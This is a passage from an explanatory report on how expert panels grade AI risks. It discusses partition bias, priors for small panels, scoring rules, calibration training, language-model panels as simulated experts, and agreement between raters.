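| A weather event covering five of seven possibilities | 50% or 71% | 57% or 67% | 0.47 |
| A job candidate gets the offer | 50% or 10% | 60% or 48% | 0.31 |

Chance could explain the differences between the averages for the league and the shares, although another test did detect an effect for the league. Most effects were also smaller than in 2003. In a further test, participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that would pay $50 if a particular share rose the most. In the original study, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested many. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. They still describe the replication as mostly successful.

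The job candidate question is the closest to an expert panel's task, because participants first read evidence, in this case part of a recommendation letter. The wording still moved the average by 12 points. The implied λ is only a rough guide, since some participants probably ignored the hint in the wording. The lean could be stronger when people see five labelled boxes, because they will almost certainly notice the categories.

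Asking for ranges doesn't remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, and their answers also depended on the number of categories. Panels that use the IDEA protocol's ranges can partly avoid this by asking about a quantity, such as the number of data leaks, without showing the grades. But Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for quantities too, so the organisers should also avoid dividing the quantity into intervals for the experts.

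### Could five grades have raised the MIT probabilities?

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 points among five severity grades, so an equal share for "catastrophic" was 20%. Experts who thought that grade less likely than 20% would have reported a higher probability than they believed if they leaned towards equal shares. The study did not test for this, so what follows is an inference from the experiments above.

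The table shows the belief that would have produced each of four reported averages and the study's 10% reference level. These beliefs are calculated using the λ from the Sunday question and the λ from the job question.

| Reported chance of catastrophe | Belief if λ is 0.15 | Belief if λ is 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities, business as usual) | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| 18% (power centralisation, business as usual) | 17.6% | 17.1% |
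| 12.8% (false information, business as usual) | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| 10% (the study's reference level) | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 7% (competitive dynamics, pragmatic mitigations) | 4.7% | 1.2% |

The lean cannot explain the highest figures, which are already close to 20%, but it matters much more for the low ones. Saeri and colleagues report that even with pragmatic mitigations, experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If λ were 0.25, a panel that saw no chance of catastrophe would still report 5%. The count of 18 risks at or above 10% under business as usual may also be too high, because a risk reported at just over 10% could reflect a belief of 6% to 8%.

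Fox and Clemen's results suggest that the lean toward 20% is stronger where people know less. This could change the order of the risks, whereas an equally strong lean for every risk would not. Experts could give an obscure risk a higher chance of catastrophe than a well-studied one simply because they had less reason to move away from 20%.

There are reasons to think the effect was modest. The experts rated only risks in their own fields and could revise their answers twice. At least some of them were willing to give a grade 0%. One expert on discrimination gave 70% to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and nothing to the other three grades. The researchers also describe the panel's averages as consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, though agreement that loose would not rule out experts reporting 5% when they believed 2%.

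Knowledge of a field may not help much if the field has no catastrophes to learn from, as with misalignment. Saeri and colleagues interpret the wide spread of points across the middle and top grades as uncertainty about how much harm will occur. But people who leaned towards giving every grade 20% would produce a similar spread.

An experiment could separate these explanations. The organisers could randomly assign half the panel the original five grades and the other half six grades, with "catastrophic" split at 100 million deaths. Both groups would answer the same question about more than 1 million deaths. If the second group gave its top two grades a higher total than the first group gave "catastrophic", the difference would show how strongly the layout affected the answers. As another check, a third group could use a version with the lowest grades merged.

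### Spreading cases over the scale

Partition dependence affects how someone divides probability for one case. People who grade many cases have a related habit, which is to use the whole scale even if the cases don't warrant it. The psychologist Allen Parducci explained this in the 1960s with range-frequency theory. In this theory, a judgement is a compromise between a case's position in the range of cases and its rank among them:

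J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the share of the range that lies below the case, and F is the share of the other cases that lie below it. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and the result, J, runs from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. If w were 0, only rank would matter, and a rater with five grades would put a fifth of the cases in each.

Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of leaking data, and a rater sees it in a batch whose chances run from 1% to 9%. The chatbot is in the middle of the range, so R is 0.5. If 80% of the others in the batch are safer, F is 0.8. With w at 0.5, J is 0.65, or 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, which rounds to a grade of 4. In a batch with the same range where only 20% of the others are safer, the same chatbot gets 2.4, which rounds to 2.

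Adding a single extreme case can also lower the grades of the others. If a product with a 17% chance of a leak is added to the first batch, the chatbot's position in the range falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its grade drops from 3.6 to about 3.1, even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci describes an experiment in which people won small sums by turning over cards and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group's prizes ranged from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly near the top of that range. The other group's ranged from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. The theory predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

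Parducci also compares ratings of items near the middle of the range in ten pairs of conditions, using qualities such as the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks. In every pair, these items were rated lower when most of the other items were high, by between 11% and 42% of the length of the scale. On a five-grade scale, that would be between about half a grade and one and two-thirds grades. More recent experiments on colour, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, also found shifts of a size that the theory can predict.

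These experiments used scales such as "very dissatisfying" to "very satisfying", which have no fixed meaning. A rubric with numerical cut-points leaves less room for context than one that depends on adjectives, because an expert who thinks the chance is 5% can look up its grade. In the MIT study, the average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. Someone who rated only weapons, dangerous capabilities and misalignment would have had no mild risks for comparison, and might have graded all three lower than a colleague who also rated privacy and toxic content. This would work against the lean towards 20%, but nobody has tested it for this panel.

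Organisers can reduce the effect by giving every rater the same varied set of cases in random order and asking for an estimate of the quantity before the grade.

### The analyst's prior in a small panel

Analysts can also introduce a prior when they analyse the ratings. Suppose seven experts each choose one of five grades and nobody chooses "catastrophic". The observed share is 0%, but experts outside the panel might choose that grade. If 35% of experts in the field would choose it, a random panel of seven would include none of them about 5% of the time.

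A Dirichlet prior deals with this by adding imaginary experts to the panel. The estimated share for grade g is

(n_g + A × m_g) ÷ (N + A)

where n_g is the number of real experts who chose the grade and N is the size of the panel. A is the total weight of the prior, or the number of imaginary experts, and m_g is the share of them assigned to grade g.

The table uses two priors, each with the weight of five imaginary experts. The uniform prior assigns one expert to each grade. The sceptical prior divides the weight into shares of 30%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5%, so "catastrophic" gets 0.25 of an expert.

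| Grade | Experts | Observed share | Uniform prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| Minor | 2 | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Substantial | 3 | 43% | 33% | 33% |
| Severe | 1 | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0% | 8.3% | 2.1% |

For "catastrophic", the uniform prior gives 1 ÷ 12, or 8.3%, and the sceptical prior gives 0.25 ÷ 12, or 2.1%. This fourfold difference comes entirely from the priors, since none of the seven experts chose that grade. If there were 70 experts and still none chose it, the same priors would give 1.3% and 0.3%. The ratio would be the same, but both figures would be too small to matter for most purposes.

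The uniform prior also depends on how the analyst partitions the scale. If the analyst splits "catastrophic" into two grades and adds one imaginary expert to each of the six grades, the combined share of the two new grades becomes 2 ÷ 13, or 15.4%, even though the panel's answers haven't changed. An analyst can avoid this by setting the prior for the whole catastrophic range, then dividing it between the new grades.

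The 8.3% is the estimated probability that another expert from the same field would choose "catastrophic", not the probability that the system will cause a catastrophe. Estimating that would require an assumption about how often the experts are right, such as the error rates in the first example.

### Where a prior can come from

The most familiar source of a prior is a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. If 5% of similar systems turned out to be high-risk, 5% is a natural starting point. But every system belongs to many classes. Suppose a company is grading an AI agent that schedules hospital appointments, and the evidence about it is five times as probable for a high-risk system as for any other. The figures below are invented.

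| Reference class | Share that were high-risk | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Office software | 2% | 9% |
| Medical software | 8% | 30% |
| AI agents with access to patient records | 25% (3 of 12) | 63% |

The last class resembles the new system most closely, but it has only 12 members, so the true share could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%. A wider class gives a more stable figure, but its cases are less similar to the new system. One reasonable compromise is to start with the wide class's share and adjust it using the narrow class's cases, with the same formula as the Dirichlet prior. If the 8% for medical software counts as 12 imaginary cases, the 12 real ones move the prior to about 17%. The organisers should choose their approach before they see the ratings, because otherwise they may be tempted to pick the class that gives the answer they want.

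A panel's earlier round can also provide a prior, which works well if new experts or new evidence have arrived since then. But if the same people answer again from the same evidence, using this prior counts their opinions twice. In a Delphi study, the final round should therefore replace the earlier ones instead of being added to them.

When an old round of ratings serves as the prior, its weight matters as much as its content. Suppose 200 experts graded a system last year and 5% of them chose "catastrophic". This year, after a serious incident, all seven members of a new panel choose it. If last year's answers keep their full weight of 200, the estimated share of experts who would choose "catastrophic" rises only to 8.2%. If the analyst reduces their weight to 5, it rises to 60%. Last year's experts had not seen the incident, so it makes little sense for their answers to outweigh the new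 panel's.

Grade quotas are a third option. The organisers might tell raters to put 80% of systems in "low", 15% in "medium" and 5% in "high". This prevents raters from bunching systems in the middle or spreading them evenly across the scale, but it also fixes the share of systems in each grade before anyone has assessed them. If 12 of 100 systems are truly high-risk and the quota is five, even a perfect rater must grade at least seven of them too low. If only one is high-risk, the rater must grade at least four others too high.

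A quota fixes the share of systems that receive each grade, whatever the evidence. Grades set this way are relative, so they cannot show whether a system is safe enough to release. To judge that, the organisers can use the same percentages as a prior, which evidence can override, and let the ratings change how many systems receive each grade. If they show raters the expected shares as guidance, they should not apply the prior again afterwards.

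### When a strong prior meets a real warning

Critics can object that new AI systems have no reference class. A prior based on older software would then reflect conditions that no longer hold, and if it gave "high" a probability of only 1 in 1,000, it could outweigh a justified warning from the experts.

The first part of this objection is well supported. Jackson and colleagues explain that the methods developed for nuclear plants and aircraft assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. AI systems work in much more open-ended settings, and language models can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. A record of past failures may be of little use in judging a system with new abilities.

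An AI system without precedent may still have parts with precedents. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic nuclear accident by breaking it into smaller failures and assigning a probability to each. Murray and colleagues similarly divide cyberattacks into steps. Even if there is no record of attacks by a new model, there are records of how often deceptive emails succeed and how quickly companies detect intruders. These records provide priors for some of the steps, and the experts judge the rest. Dividing the problem this way does not account for types of failure that nobody has thought to include, so the organisers should reserve some probability for them.

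Leaving out the prior amounts to treating the grades as equally likely, which is itself a strong assumption. It is more useful to ask how much evidence would change someone's mind. The table uses the rater from the first example and assumes that every further rater has the same error rates and judges independently. In every row except the last, "low" and "medium" share the remaining probability in the original ratio of 80 to 15. In the last row, all three grades are equally likely.

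| Prior for "high" | After one "high" rating | After two | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 68% |
| 5% | 34% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| 33% | 73% | 91% | 97% | Over 99% |

If the prior probability of "high" is 0.1%, it takes five independent warnings to make "high" the most probable grade by a clear margin. If the raters all rely on the same test result, five warnings may provide little more evidence than one. The objection that a strong prior can outweigh a warning is therefore correct, especially for a small panel whose members share sources. A prior of exactly zero is worse, because no evidence can raise it.

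How much damage this does depends on how the organisers use the result. If they publish only the most probable grade, a system with two "high" ratings is still graded below "high", and readers don't see the warning. If they publish the probability of "high", readers can see that it has risen from 0.1% to 5%. Suppose that delaying a release costs $1 million and releasing a high-risk system would cause $50 million of damage. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 2%, so two "high" ratings would justify it even under the most sceptical prior in the table.

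The best reply to the objection is to report the result under several priors. If they all lead to the same decision, the choice of prior doesn't matter; otherwise, the organisers can state at which prior the decision changes. In the example, one "high" rating raises the probability above 10% for anyone whose prior was above about 1.1%, and above 50% for anyone whose prior was above about 9%. Readers can compare these thresholds with their own prior without having to accept the panel's.

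This only works if the range of priors is fair. A developer who wants a low grade could report three priors that are all close to zero, so someone without a stake in the outcome should choose the range before the ratings arrive. The range should include at least one prior based on past cases and one that gives serious weight to the top grade.

A report should vary the error rates as well as the prior, because both are often guesses. In the first example, if the rater says "high" for 15% of low-risk systems instead of 5%, the probability that the new system is high-risk after her warning falls from 34% to 20%. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities and update them as results arrive from benchmarks, incidents and exercises in which testers attack a system. They note that well-calibrated figures for such networks are difficult to get from experts.

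## How is calibration measured, and does training improve it?

Experts' probabilities can only improve a risk estimate if they are reasonably well calibrated. When outcomes become known, a panel's organisers can score each forecast and see whether the errors run in one direction. If outcomes never become known, they have to test the experts on similar questions with known answers. Training can reduce some of the errors these tests reveal, but the benefits don't always carry over to other tasks.

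### The ranked probability score

A score for ordered grades should treat a near miss as better than a wild one. The ranked probability score (RPS) does this by checking the forecast at every cut-point. For K grades, it is

RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (F₍K₋₁₎ − O₍K₋₁₎)²] ÷ (K − 1)

where Fₖ is the expert's probability that the outcome will be grade k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome was grade k or lower and 0 if it was higher. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast scores 1.

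Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 to five grades, ordered from lowest to highest. The table shows the calculation of her score for two possible outcomes.

| Cut-point | Her probability of a grade below it | Squared error if grade 4 occurs | Squared error if grade 1 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.6400 |
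| Between 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Average (RPS) | | 0.103 | 0.428 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave every grade a 20% probability would score 0.15 if grade 4 occurred and 0.30 if grade 1 occurred. The expert does better than this baseline if grade 4 occurs and worse if grade 1 occurs.

The more familiar Brier score adds up the squared errors for the individual grades and ignores their order. Suppose the outcome is "catastrophic" and two experts had each given that grade 40%. The first put the remaining 60% on "severe", and the second put it on "negligible". Both get a Brier score of 0.72, but their ranked probability scores are 0.09 and 0.36.

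Neither score rewards exaggerated confidence. If an expert believes there is a 60% chance that the outcome will fall below a cut-point, her expected squared error there is 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.33 if she reports 90%.

The ranked probability score doesn't require anyone to number the grades, but it gives every cut-point the same weight, so it penalises confusing "negligible" with "minor" as much as confusing "severe" with "catastrophic". Organisers who care most about catastrophes can give the top cut-point more weight, as long as they choose the weights before they see the results.

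Even then, the score provides little information about how well experts forecast rare events. Suppose an expert lowers her probability of a "catastrophic" outcome from 5% to 1% and moves the difference to "severe". Her score improves by only 0.0006 each time no catastrophe happens and worsens by about 0.019 if one does. She would need more than 30 cases without a catastrophe to offset the loss from one. A panel's average score therefore mostly reflects how well it forecasts the milder grades.

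### Reliability diagrams

A score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. If 5% of systems are high-risk, an expert who gives every system a 5% chance of being high-risk is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose which system to inspect.

A reliability diagram shows calibration separately. The organisers group an expert's forecasts by the probability she stated and plot how often the event happened in each group. Despite its name, the diagram does not measure agreement between raters. In this invented example, an expert has estimated the chance that each of 370 AI products will leak data within a year.

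| Stated chance | Products | Leaks | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 30% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |

If we plot stated chances on the horizontal axis and observed frequencies on the vertical axis, a perfectly calibrated expert's points lie on the diagonal. Three of this expert's points lie above it, so she mostly underestimates the risk. The second row is the clearest evidence, because 18 or more leaks among 100 products would occur only about 1% of the time if the true chance were 10%. The 11 leaks in the last row are close to the 12 that her forecast implies. Her expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated chance and observed frequency, weighted by the number of products, is 4.3 percentage points.

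A five-grade scale needs four calibration diagrams, one for each cut-point. The diagram for the lowest cut-point would show how often harm was "minor" or worse, and the diagram for the highest would show how often it was "catastrophic". An expert can be well calibrated at the lower cut-points and badly calibrated at the highest, but there will usually be too few cases at the highest to show this.

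Related cases distort these diagrams as they distort Cooke's accuracy score, because one shared cause can make many sound forecasts look wrong at once. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard those events as independent. They suggest that efforts to train people for calibration "may be misplaced". This objection applies strongly to a handful of AI catastrophes with shared causes and much less to hundreds of separate products.

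### Seed questions as a test

Seed questions let organisers check calibration without a long wait for outcomes. Cooke's model uses them to set performance weights, but organisers can also use them to test whether experts' ranges are too narrow. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value.

A good seed question has an answer that the experts don't know and can't look up, and estimating it takes the same kind of reasoning as the real task. A cybersecurity panel might estimate how many of 500 companies detected a simulated intrusion within a day, before the testers publish the results. To test grades directly, the organisers could describe past incidents using only what people knew on the first day. The experts would then assign a probability to each severity grade, and the organisers would score those probabilities against the eventual harm.

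A short test catches only large errors. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate has about a 4% chance of giving ranges that contain the true answer on 15 or fewer of 20 questions, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for failing. But an expert whose ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time would still pass 63% of such tests. She would pass only 13% of tests with 100 questions and a similarly strict threshold.

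### Tests for grades that never resolve

Seed questions cannot reveal the true probability of an unprecedented attack. In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz propose two tests that any trustworthy estimator should still pass. Its estimates should be accurate and calibrated on proxies, which are similar tasks with known answers, and they should move in the right direction in response to relevant evidence. Failing either test is a reason to reject the estimator, but passing both does not prove that its estimates of the real risk are correct.

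The researchers applied these tests to panels of language models, with each model playing several experts, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst. For the proxy test, they took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order.

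| Benchmark | Hidden result | Correlation with the true results | Average error, in points | Error from using the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | One of 10 AI agents' success at finding, exploiting or fixing software flaws | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | One of 20 agents' success on 40 hacking puzzles | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | One of 23 agents' success on 1,507 software vulnerabilities | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

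These high correlations don't show that the estimates are calibrated. Estimates of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with true values of 20%, 40% and 60%, even though each estimate is half the true value. The average errors and expected calibration errors are therefore better evidence. The expected calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 points. On BountyBench, part of the correlation also comes from an easy distinction between types of task, because agents fixed flaws much more often than they found them. Using only the average for each type of task as the estimate gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

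The models' uncertainty estimates were much worse. The range of plausible values given with each estimate contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The ranges had no fixed confidence level, so their overconfidence can't be measured exactly, but treating them as 90% ranges would have been overconfident. A panel can evidently give good central estimates but poor ranges, which matters for a risk grade because the chance of the top grade depends on the range.

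To test sensitivity to evidence, the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Most of the information came from knowing which agents had taken the test. The models might have memorised the results, so the researchers also asked them to recall Cybench scores without any other information. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 points for Opus 4.1, roughly three to four times as large as before, so memory alone does not explain the accuracy.

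The researchers also repeated a study in which human experts had estimated how much ice sheets would add to sea levels. When they gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after the original study, its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that the estimates respond to evidence, but not that they moved by the right amount.

### A disagreement caused by the question

Another check compared GPT-5.1 with human experts. For the malware estimates by Murray and colleagues, the model differed from one of the two human groups by an average of 5 points, whereas the human groups differed from each other by almost 17. This is reassuring about the model's reasoning but is little evidence of its accuracy, since nobody knows which group was right.

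In a study of ransomware, one disagreement between human and simulated experts came from the wording of a question. The question asked for the average ransom from a successful attack, and the worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In each language-model panel, four of the five simulated experts started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000 and so the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing. When the researchers specified that the question concerned only victims who pay, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

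The lower answer was defensible, because the original question asked about all successful attacks. Without the written reasoning, the difference between the answers would have looked like a disagreement about how much criminals earn. Feedback made the confusion worse. After being shown that the others disagreed, the one Opus expert that had started from the higher figure treated its estimate as an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000.

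Clearer wording may not explain every gap. With the most capable AI model in the study, the Opus panel expected 175 groups of attackers, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 30 for the human experts. The panels mentioned the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement, and their reasons did not explain why their numbers differed so much.

### Why success on a proxy may not carry over

A hidden benchmark score usually lies between scores the panel can see, but a catastrophe would lie far outside anything on record. The CyberGym results show this problem on a small scale, as the panels' largest calibration error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent they could see. The models also diverged most from human experts on distant years and on much more capable AI.

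How much error is acceptable also depends on the size of the probabilities. An average error of 5 percentage points is excellent for success rates that range from 0% to 90%, but useless for deciding whether a catastrophe has a 0.1% or a 2% chance, a 20-fold difference that could change the grade.

In real attacks, people also change their behaviour, as criminals look for easier targets and companies improve their defences. Benchmark tasks stay the same, so a panel that is good at predicting how models perform on them may still be poor at predicting how people will respond to those models.

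Proxy tests are still worthwhile, because there is little reason to trust a panel's estimates for a whole cyberattack if it cannot estimate a hidden benchmark score. They are most convincing when the proxy resembles one step in the risk. For example, a panel that accurately predicts how well a model exploits software flaws has given better evidence for its estimates of technical attacks than for its estimates of how many people would attempt them.

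### Training people to judge probabilities

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to match their confidence to their accuracy. Participants made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. This suggests that an expert panel would benefit from one thorough round of feedback but would gain too little from thousands of practice questions to justify the effort.

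The strongest evidence that training improves calibration comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research agency of the United States intelligence services. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned participants to receive probability training, training in imagining different scenarios, or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Participants then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Training improved their calibration and their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not.

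*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the experiment for four years. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better). Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% to 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

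Training provides a consistent but modest benefit. Someone who always gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 54% chance would score 0.42, and raising that to 56% would improve the score to about 0.38. The training is still worthwhile because it takes less than an hour, and taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make people more accurate.

These averages include only people who attempted more than 30 questions. In the first year, 152 untrained people did, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the training discouraged weaker forecasters from continuing, some of its apparent benefit may come from their dropping out. The larger analysis by Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit, so dropout is unlikely to explain all of it.

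Trained participants kept their advantage throughout tournaments of eight to ten months. But they could reread the material at any time, and the organisers offered training again at the start of each tournament, so the results don't show how long the benefit of a single session would last without reminders.

Training may help a Delphi panel less than it helps people working alone, perhaps because panelists learn some of the same lessons from discussion. In the tournament's second year, untrained people who worked alone were much less accurate than everyone else. Among teams, whose members could discuss their reasons, training made no clear difference in the first or last week of a question, though trained teams did better in between.

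The most useful lesson may have been to look for reference classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on a reference class had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked box. Questions with obvious precedents may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that looking for a reference class made forecasts more accurate. But it suggests a limit on how much the training can help with forecasting AI catastrophes, which have few precedents.

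### Better calibration or just less confidence?

Training can appear to improve calibration when it only makes people less confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about the populations of cities and gave 90% confidence ranges for 20 more.

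The course takes three to four hours and includes several practice tests with feedback. It also teaches people to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of an answer. She imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if her answer is correct and a spin of a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her figure. The course then has her assume her answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

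In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become overconfident by looking for evidence that supports the answer they have already chosen. They had participants list reasons for and against each possible answer before stating their confidence.

The analysts' ranges, which had been far too narrow, improved by about one standard deviation after the course taught people to start with very wide ones. But on the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident before the course and became more so by about 0.4 standard deviations, which a test of the ranges alone would have missed. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered people's confidence and did not make them better at judging when they were right.

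The study had no control group, so practice may account for some of the change. It also provides no evidence about lasting effects, because most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course.

For a panel that divides 100 points among five grades, becoming less confident usually means spreading the points more evenly. Training that lowers confidence could therefore strengthen the lean towards 20% for each grade. No experiment here tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to measure the direction of a panel's errors before trying to correct them.

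Feedback can also affect skills differently. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two kinds of feedback and measured calibration separately from the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence. A panel that receives only an overall score would not know which of the two skills it needs to improve.

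### Training people to use the scale in the same way

An expert can estimate probabilities very well and still give the wrong grade because she misunderstands the rubric. Frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for managers who appraise their staff, addresses this by using graded examples to teach raters to use a scale in the same way.

An AI risk panel could follow the same steps. The trainer explains each grade and gives an example. The experts then grade several practice cases independently and compare their answers with reference grades the trainer prepared in advance. The trainer explains each difference. For example, if half the experts graded the kidney formula from the MIT study as "severe" because they counted every death, the trainer would tell them whether to subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway.

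The two kinds of training correct different errors. In the earlier example, two experts both rated a chatbot "low" risk. If its true chance of leaking data is 8%, its correct grade under the rubric is "moderate" (1% to 10%).

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a leak | 0.5% | 4% |
| Use of the scale | Follows the rubric | Calls anything under 5% "low" |
| Grade before training | Low | Low |
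| Grade after learning to use the scale | Low | Moderate |

Frame-of-reference training corrects Expert 2's grade but doesn't help Expert 1, whose estimate is wrong. Probability training might help Expert 1, but it would not teach Expert 2 where the "low" grade ends. A panel could therefore disagree more after training, even though its grades are more accurate.

The main danger of frame-of-reference training is that it can spread the trainer's mistakes. If the trainer wrongly teaches that a certain kind of system is "low" risk, the experts will agree more closely on a wrong rating. It is safer to use past incidents with known harms as practice cases, and to correct how experts apply the definitions but not their opinions about unresolved risks. The practice cases should also cover the whole scale, because raters judge new cases partly by comparison with earlier ones.

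Participants in the training experiments above answered general knowledge questions, estimated city populations or forecast world events. None graded AI risks, so applying the results to an AI panel involves some guesswork. A direct trial would be fairly simple. Organisers could randomly assign experts to probability training, frame-of-reference training, both or neither. Everyone would then estimate small harms that resolve within a year and grade a set of fictional incidents with known casualties and costs. A second test after six months would show whether the benefits last.

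Such a trial would need a large panel. In the geopolitical tournament, the benefit of training was about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two. A trial that split a panel as large as MIT's 272 experts into two equal groups would have a good chance of detecting the larger effects but could easily miss the smaller ones.

### Are AI experts calibrated about AI?

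Organisers can often check forecasts about AI's abilities within months, such as predictions of the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, but they can rarely do this for forecasts about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Nobody can yet say whether that estimate is well calibrated.

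A track record on AI's abilities does not settle the question either, because a new ability is only the first stage of a catastrophe. Experts can overestimate the probability of one stage and underestimate that of another, as in this invented example.

| | True chance | Expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A model gains a dangerous ability by 2030 | 80% | 40% |
| The ability leads to a catastrophe, if a model gains it | 1% | 10% |
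| Both | 0.8% | 4% |

The expert greatly underestimates technical progress but overestimates the chance of catastrophe by a factor of five. If her forecasts of AI's abilities turned out too low, critics might wrongly assume that she had also underestimated the danger. An expert who predicted every benchmark score correctly could still overestimate the chance that those abilities lead to catastrophe.

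A forecasting record is still useful for questions similar to those that produced it. In the geopolitical tournament, the researchers placed the top 2% of first-year forecasters in special teams for the second year. The forecasts these people made in the first week of a question averaged a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for trained members of ordinary teams. The top forecasters showed no sign of falling back towards the average, so their early success was not just luck, though working with other strong forecasters probably also helped.

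AI experts could build a similar record for each stage that leads to a harm by forecasting how models will score on new tests, how many companies will report AI-assisted attacks and how often defenders will stop them. This record would show which parts of an expert's reasoning have been accurate so far, but it would not validate a 3% chance of extinction. The MIT panel's members had no forecasting record, so the panel's size and expertise are not evidence that its probabilities of catastrophe are calibrated.

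## How far do experts agree when they grade the same thing?

Organisers can check whether different experts give the same case the same grade, even though nobody can yet score experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe against outcomes. If experts grade differently, a system might pass one assessor's review and fail another's. Studies of experts grading AI systems and related risks report anything from almost perfect agreement to less agreement than chance would produce. Some of that variation comes from the experts and their rubrics, and some from how the researchers calculated agreement.

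### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases to which two raters give the same grade. It can be high even if neither rater knows anything. If two people each call 95% of systems "low" at random, they will agree on about 90% of the systems. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave out grades at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below it.

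Suppose two raters grade 100 AI systems. They agree that 90 are "low", and each calls five systems "high", but not the same five.

| | Rater 2 says "low" | Rater 2 says "high" |
|---|---|---|
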